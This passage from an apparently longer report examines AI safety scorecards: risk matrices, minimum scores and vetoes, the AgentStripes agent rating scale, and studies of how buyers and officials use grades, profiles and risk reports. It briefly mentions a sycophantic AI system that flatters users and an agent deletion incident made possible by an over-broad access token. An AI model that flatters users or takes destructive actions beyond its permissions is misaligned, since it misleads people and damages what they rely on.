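Talbot, a risk practitioner who agrees with many of the critics' findings, objects that they study the matrix without considering the information people put into it. A well-defined matrix used by experienced people might do better than the mathematics suggests. But *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) casts doubt on those inputs. Different assessors gave the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings, and the scatter remained high even after long reflection.

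*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) offers a more constructive reply. It proposes a way to produce warnings from a matrix, using probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be, and a consistent way to evaluate them. This addresses much of Cox's criticism, and weather services could plausibly use it because they already issue forecasts all the time. For AI, it might work for fraud or leaked data if someone collected the incident records, but it can't yet do much for threats that have never materialised.

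Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements embedded in them, but he did not call for a ban. His advice is also good for AI scorecards. Most of them are not matrices and his proofs don't apply to them directly, but sorting things into a few bands and then ranking by band can still reverse the true order.

### Minimum rules, vetoes and published weights

Grading a model or company by its weakest area prevents a strong area from hiding a weak one. The index's worst-case view doesn't do this, because it takes the minimum only among versions of the same item. Taking the minimum across the four areas gives different results.

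| Company | Average of four areas | Lowest area |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 59.8 (manipulation) |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 55.4 (manipulation) |
| xAI | 59.6 | 41.4 (manipulation) |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 48.1 (manipulation) |
| Google | 50.9 | 37.4 (manipulation) |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 39.1 (manipulation) |
| Meta | 33.9 | 31.3 (manipulation) |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 23.5 (cyber offence) |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 (weapons) |

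If companies were ranked by their lowest area score, Z.ai would overtake xAI, and Alibaba would overtake Google. Manipulation would determine the result for seven of the nine companies, and it is the area where the altered items and the graders were least reliable. The lowest score would count in the same way whether it came from a dangerous model or a bad test. The other scores would have no effect, so a company with 90, 90, 90 and 40 would tie with one that scored 40 in every area.

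A veto is more selective. It leaves the average alone unless a result falls below a stated limit, as in the eight-dimension profile that Raza and colleagues proposed. Whoever sets the limits can confine them to harms that good results elsewhere can't make up for. But a model near the limit can pass or fail by chance. Suppose the limit is 50% on a test with 100 items, and a model would handle 52% of such items safely in the long run. It would still fall below the limit about three times in ten. With several vetoes, more models would fail by chance. Testing again when a result is near the limit could reduce this.

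Publishing the weights lets other people find these faults but doesn't remove them. Anyone can work out from what the team published that one questionnaire provides a quarter of the Systemic Risk Index's overall score. But weights that nobody has tested against real harm are still guesses, and readers may trust them too much because they are published.

### A range beside the headline

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Algen.AI combine several of these remedies in *AgentStripes*. Their scale rates a released version of an AI agent, not a model, from 0 to 7 stripes. It covers 40 features, such as a limit on how long the agent can run and a requirement that a person approve consequential actions. Language models rate each feature from 0 to 3.

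The type of evidence then determines how much of the available credit a rating earns. Documentation alone earns 50%, code 70%, the developer's own test runs 85%, and testing by an outside assessor 100%. Features whose failure would do more harm get a weight of 3, and others get 2 or 1. The result is a score from 0 to 100, with one stripe for each 12.5 points.

Three sets of minimum requirements, which the paper calls gates, can hold an agent below the level its score would otherwise give it. For instance, an agent with inadequate protection against endless runs can't get more than one stripe, however good the rest of it is. No agent can get more than two stripes until someone has shown its main safety features working in actual runs.

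The paper illustrates the range with an invented agent that earns 8.2 of 16 weighted points, or 51.25 out of 100. The judges couldn't rate one minor feature, and counting it as zero lowers the score to 8.2 out of 17, or 48.24. Naik and colleagues report both figures, which fall on either side of 50, the boundary between three and four stripes. The agent is limited to two stripes either way, because nobody has shown the safety features in actual runs. If the missing feature had been a safety requirement, the report would have given one stripe, with a range of one to two.

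The method was applied to 30 public agents, using only their code and documentation. It gave 17 agents one stripe and one agent two stripes. It couldn't settle a level for the other 12 because the judges hadn't seen the files they needed. An ordinary average would have given all 30 a score without showing that evidence was missing for 12 of them. The minimum requirements, not the weights, decided the levels, which suggests that critics of a scorecard like this one should look at its thresholds first.

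The range doesn't capture all the uncertainty. When judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of evidence. A reader who saw "two stripes, range two to two" might conclude that the level was certain, even though a different selection could have changed it.

AgentStripes also does arithmetic on ordinal ratings. A "strong" feature that appears only in the documentation earns 0.50, while an "adequate" one in the code earns 0.47, so a safeguard that is only described can score higher than one that has been built. In the version that Naik and colleagues tested, some newer practices, including limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, counted only if they raised the score. An agent with the kind of all-powerful token that led to the PocketOS deletion would therefore have lost no points for it.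 Naik and colleagues have corrected that rule for the next version and acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the settings or validated the levels.

For Models A and B, a publisher could use all these remedies in little more space than a letter grade. Suppose it announces a minimum score of 50 in each area and a margin of 4 points on the average. Model A's entry would read, "No grade: manipulation is 40, below the minimum of 50." Model B's would read, "B, range B to B+, lowest area cyber at 70." The weights and separate scores could go on the next page. A buyer who wanted Model A only for code review might fairly complain that the manipulation minimum was irrelevant, but would know which result to set aside.

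## What decision-makers understand and do with a scorecard

A buyer who reads "No grade: manipulation is 40, below the minimum of 50" should know that the publisher chose the minimum and that the 40 doesn't cover leaks of customer data. The buyer then has to act sensibly on the result. Researchers can ask people whether they understand a scorecard, test whether they do, or watch what they decide. These methods can give different results, because a security chief may feel sure what a B means and be wrong, or may understand it and still buy the cheapest model.

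Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which officials or executives made decisions from different summaries of a model's safety. The nearest studies of AI used small groups of volunteers, interviewees and online workers, and most recorded opinions rather than decisions. The best evidence on simple grades comes from studies of restaurants and supermarkets.

### Twenty-one volunteers and a dashboard

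Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people they could easily recruit to try the dashboard of the Systemic Risk Index. The volunteers explored it freely, with no task to complete, and then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. These are seven of the statements, shortened, with the number of people who gave each a 4 or 5:

| Statement | Agreed (of 21) |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
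| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing a worst case or an average | 17 |
| I understand how capability weights affect the ranking | 16 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score is not enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

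The volunteers were much more confident about reading the number than about its limits. This is worrying for scorecards in general, because the dashboard comes with more explanation than most. It lists the benchmarks behind each grade, and 15 of the 21 volunteers said they could easily find the sources, methods and limitations.

Nobody tested the volunteers, so their real understanding could be higher or lower than they reported. For example, 14 said they understood how capability weights "are determined", but the survey can't show how many of them realised that users set the weight themselves with a slider. A short quiz would have helped, for instance by asking whether a score of 85.7 for weapons means that a company's models refuse about 86% of such requests in real use (it doesn't). The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have understood a bare letter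 or a plain table any better.

### What policy staff asked for

Reuel and colleagues interviewed possible users while developing Evaluation Cards, their tool for showing separate results with context. They spoke to 12 people between February and April 2026, according to their description of the method, but the paper gives the number as ten elsewhere. Five had policy roles, mostly in government, and three of them also ran evaluations or led a team that did. They probably knew far more about testing than a typical minister or purchasing manager.

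The interviewers asked what people were trying to decide when they looked at test results, what information they needed and what was usually missing. All the policy staff wanted clear takeaways, because people in their field have little time to piece together technical details. They also all wanted to know whether the developer or somebody independent had reported a result. They cared more about completeness than the technical staff did, and wanted enough documentation around a score to judge what it meant for their decision.

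The tool uses plain sentences to try to give these readers both a takeaway and its source. A letter grade would provide only the takeaway, and a table of results only the source. One interviewee described the time the tool saved as "huge". But the researchers recruited people through their own networks and showed them the tool themselves, which tends to produce polite answers. They also didn't show interviewees a letter grade or a safety case for comparison.

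EvalEval's guide for officials covers much the same needs and adds that officials should cite the date of the data. There is no evidence yet on how many officials follow the guide or whether it changes their decisions.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, product development or policy. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score didn't guarantee one. People in product and policy jobs often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, even when their own organisations had built the benchmarks for that purpose.

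If these accounts are accurate, professionals already use a score much like a veto, as a reason to say no. Publishers should then take particular care that a low score reflects a dangerous model and not a bad test. However, the interviews were about benchmarks in general, and people sometimes misremember how they made a decision.

### Choosing a model with a fuller report

The most relevant experiments tested RiskRAG, a system that drafts a report on a model's risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built it to make up for risk sections missing from model cards on Hugging Face. It finds the cards of similar models, collects the risks their developers listed, and adds harms from a database of real incidents. A language model then adapts the list to the new model. The report links each risk to particular uses and to ways of reducing it. It lists first the risks that affect many uses or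 have already caused harm. It gives no overall grade, so it is a kind of profile, but it includes some of the context that a written argument would.

The content is only partly reliable. In a test on popular model cards, the retrieval step found about three quarters of the risks that developers had listed, but only about a fifth of what it retrieved matched those lists. Rao and colleagues reasonably attribute part of the low match rate to incomplete cards, and a later step removes some irrelevant risks. Mistakes still got through. For example, one report listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only describe images.

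In the first experiment, 50 developers each read the risk section of an ordinary model card for one model and a RiskRAG report for another. For each model, they wrote an email asking their manager to approve it for a hiring task, such as filtering CVs. They then rated the reports from 1 to 5. RiskRAG scored 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary cards, and 4.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.08. It also scored higher for being easy to understand and relevant to the task, but those differences could be due to chance. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG. The researchers did not measure whether it led to better emails.

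In the second experiment, which came closer to a real decision, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs on web pages or to subtitle broadcasts. They first chose after reading short descriptions of the models. Then they read about a real incident, read a risk report on each model, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG.

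With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% with the ordinary cards. For designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. The differences amount to about two developers and three designers, too few to show that the format mattered. Media professionals didn't change their choice more often with RiskRAG.

Most people changed their choice whichever report they read. The main reason may have been that participants in both conditions read about an incident, such as a photo system labelling a Black couple as gorillas. Some people may also have switched because the researchers invited them to reconsider. It is impossible to tell, because the study had no group that reconsidered without seeing a report. It is also impossible to say whether the new choices were better, because the researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality.

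RiskRAG had a clearer effect on how people explained their choices. Three of the researchers scored the explanations. With RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks and argued better about the trade-offs, and developers also named more ways to reduce the risks. Media professionals' explanations improved too, but not by enough to rule out chance. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since anyone who has just read a list of risks and remedies can repeat some of them.

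Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the risk reports, which was appropriate because neither model was clearly better. Their confidence fell somewhat more with RiskRAG than with the other kind of report, but the difference was well within chance, and people didn't take measurably longer to decide. Rao and colleagues' conclusion that RiskRAG made people more careful therefore depends on the written explanations and on comments such as one designer's plan to "proceed cautiously".

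Most developers (58%), designers (63%) and media professionals (70%) preferred RiskRAG. Several participants said its heatmap, a coloured grid of risks, made comparison quick. Others found the grid hard to read at first or wanted the detail of ordinary text, and one designer wanted both the grid and text. The experiments support using a structured report over a vague model card, but they can't show whether a single grade would have done better or worse.

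### Labels that change opinions more than behaviour

A larger study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), shows why researchers need to measure decisions separately. The experiment involved 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three warnings of increasing severity. The mildest, which said only that the system was an AI, made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the system's moral judgement by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. A shift of 0.18 would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 43rd percentile. But the warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

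A survey after this experiment would have suggested that the stronger warnings worked. A scorecard could also appear to work if a purchasing team said it trusted a C-rated model less but then bought it anyway.

Research on certificates and trust labels has found mixed effects even on people's opinions. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence of this. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a possible explanation from earlier work, that a label raises trust in a system people consider fairly untrustworthy but not in one they already consider trustworthy. If that holds for AI models, a good grade would help an unknown developer more than a famous one.

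### Letter grades in restaurants and supermarkets

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that the grades had pushed restaurants to become cleaner. For years the case was a favourite example of what a simple public grade can do.

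*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital data and records of reported disease, and found no support for the health benefit. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. The paper found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

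Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades gave diners hardly any help in choosing.

Much of this probably applies to AI. Developers, like restaurants, have a reason to improve whatever the grade measures, and higher scores don't prove that people are safer. A scale on which most leading models get an A would be useless for comparing them. AI grades are also harder to check. Ho and his colleagues could correct the earlier finding because hospitals count patients with salmonella. Nobody keeps comparable records of harm from AI models.

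A supermarket trial directly compared a single grade with separate ratings. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) tested four labels on 1,266 products in 60 French shops. One label, Nutri-Score, gives each product a letter from A to E. Another used separate traffic lights for nutrients such as fat, sugar and salt, much like a profile. Nutri-Score worked best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%.

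This is good evidence that people in a hurry act on a single grade more readily than on a profile. But Nutri-Score had no effect on purchases of less healthy products, and it improved the overall nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by only 2.5%. The effects in shops were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. That gap is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the RiskRAG experiments, which also took place outside normal work.

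The researchers also judged the purchases with the nutrient score on which Nutri-Score is based, so they showed that shoppers followed the grade but didn't test whether it was right. This limitation matters more for AI than for food. Nutritionists broadly agree on what to count, and a shopper who picks the wrong product loses very little, but publishers of AI scorecards disagree even on whether capability should raise or lower a score.

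Risk matrices, which Cox criticised, are closer to what an official might see. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2022) tested them in two online experiments with 2,699 people for *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. A matrix wasn't always easier to understand than the same information in text. Better axis labels helped people understand how the risks compared, but design changes didn't alter their preference for reducing a risk's impact over its likelihood. As with the AI warnings, people took in the information differently but made much the same choices. The participants had no professional stake in those choices, so experienced risk managers might react differently.

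### Which summary suits which reader

The evidence for a single grade is strongest for people who make many quick choices between similar products. A member of the public choosing a chatbot and a security chief shortlisting from dozens of models are both in roughly that position, though a company's mistakes are more serious. Both would probably take more notice of a letter grade than of four separate scores, but neither the restaurant study nor the supermarket study shows that they would choose a safer model as a result.

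Separate results serve policy staff better, if each comes with a plain sentence on what it means and who reported it. The evidence for this is weak, since it consists of requests from a handful of well-informed people, but it is at least about AI. Journalists have similar needs when they check a company's claim, though on a deadline they may still use the shortest item available, as most did with Anthropic's August report.

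The RiskRAG results favour a profile that links risks to uses and remedies when a team is choosing a model for a particular job. This profile helped developers and designers give better reasons for their choice, which is useful when they must later justify it to a manager or an auditor.

No experiment has tested a scorecard level tied to a rule. Hardy and colleagues' interviews offer some indirect support for the approach, because product teams already treat a low score as a reason to stop. With a rule, a release committee also doesn't have to work out what a level implies when a score reaches the threshold, so its willingness to follow the rule matters more than how well it understands the scale.

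Evidence of this kind is scarcest for written arguments. METR's reviews show that experts with enough time can find mistakes in them. It isn't known whether a busy official would notice the same mistakes or be persuaded by the document's length and confident tone.

### An experiment that could decide

Officials may be willing to take part in suitable experiments. *What policymakers want* (The People Lab, 2026) described public programmes that differed in features such as evaluation method, sample size and location, and asked participants how effective and feasible each seemed. In *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, Bazzoli (2025) registered a plan to have Italian policymakers choose between pairs of evidence summaries. Both designs reveal what officials prefer or believe, but to compare scorecards, researchers would also need to know which decisions were good.

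They could arrange this by inventing the models. Each model would have a true failure rate for each kind of harm, hidden from participants, and a set of imperfect test results. Participants would get a specific use, such as a chatbot for teenagers, and approve one of two models, reject both or pay for another test. They would be randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups would see the same test results, presented as an overall grade, levels with a rule, a profile or a written argument. The fifth would see only price and general capability, which is what buyers supposedly rely on now.

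The scoring would have to penalize rejecting a good model as well as approving a bad one. Otherwise, a format that frightened people into rejecting every model would score best.

The cases would also have to be chosen carefully. Models A and B have identical averages, so readers given only the overall grade would have to guess which was safer for teenagers. If every case were like that, the grade would do badly because of how the cases were chosen. In most pairs, though not all, the better model should therefore have the better average. Some rules should be wrong for the use in question, to test whether readers override them. Some written arguments should have a gap, as when the hospital engineer checked one account and overlooked other passwords.

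Participants would rate their own understanding, take a short quiz, and then decide. Half would have five minutes per case, and the other half would have an hour. A single grade might well work better than the alternatives at five minutes and worse at an hour, in which case the dispute is partly about how much time readers have.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of people decide well with one format and 75% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 150 people in each group, or 750 for five groups. They would need that many for each kind of reader they wanted to study. They could feasibly find 750 security managers, but there may not be 750 officials who deal with AI safety, so each official would have to judge several cases.

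Even then, the supermarket results suggest that the effects would shrink in real use. An online marketplace that sells access to many models could test this by showing different summaries to randomly chosen business customers and recording which models they deploy.
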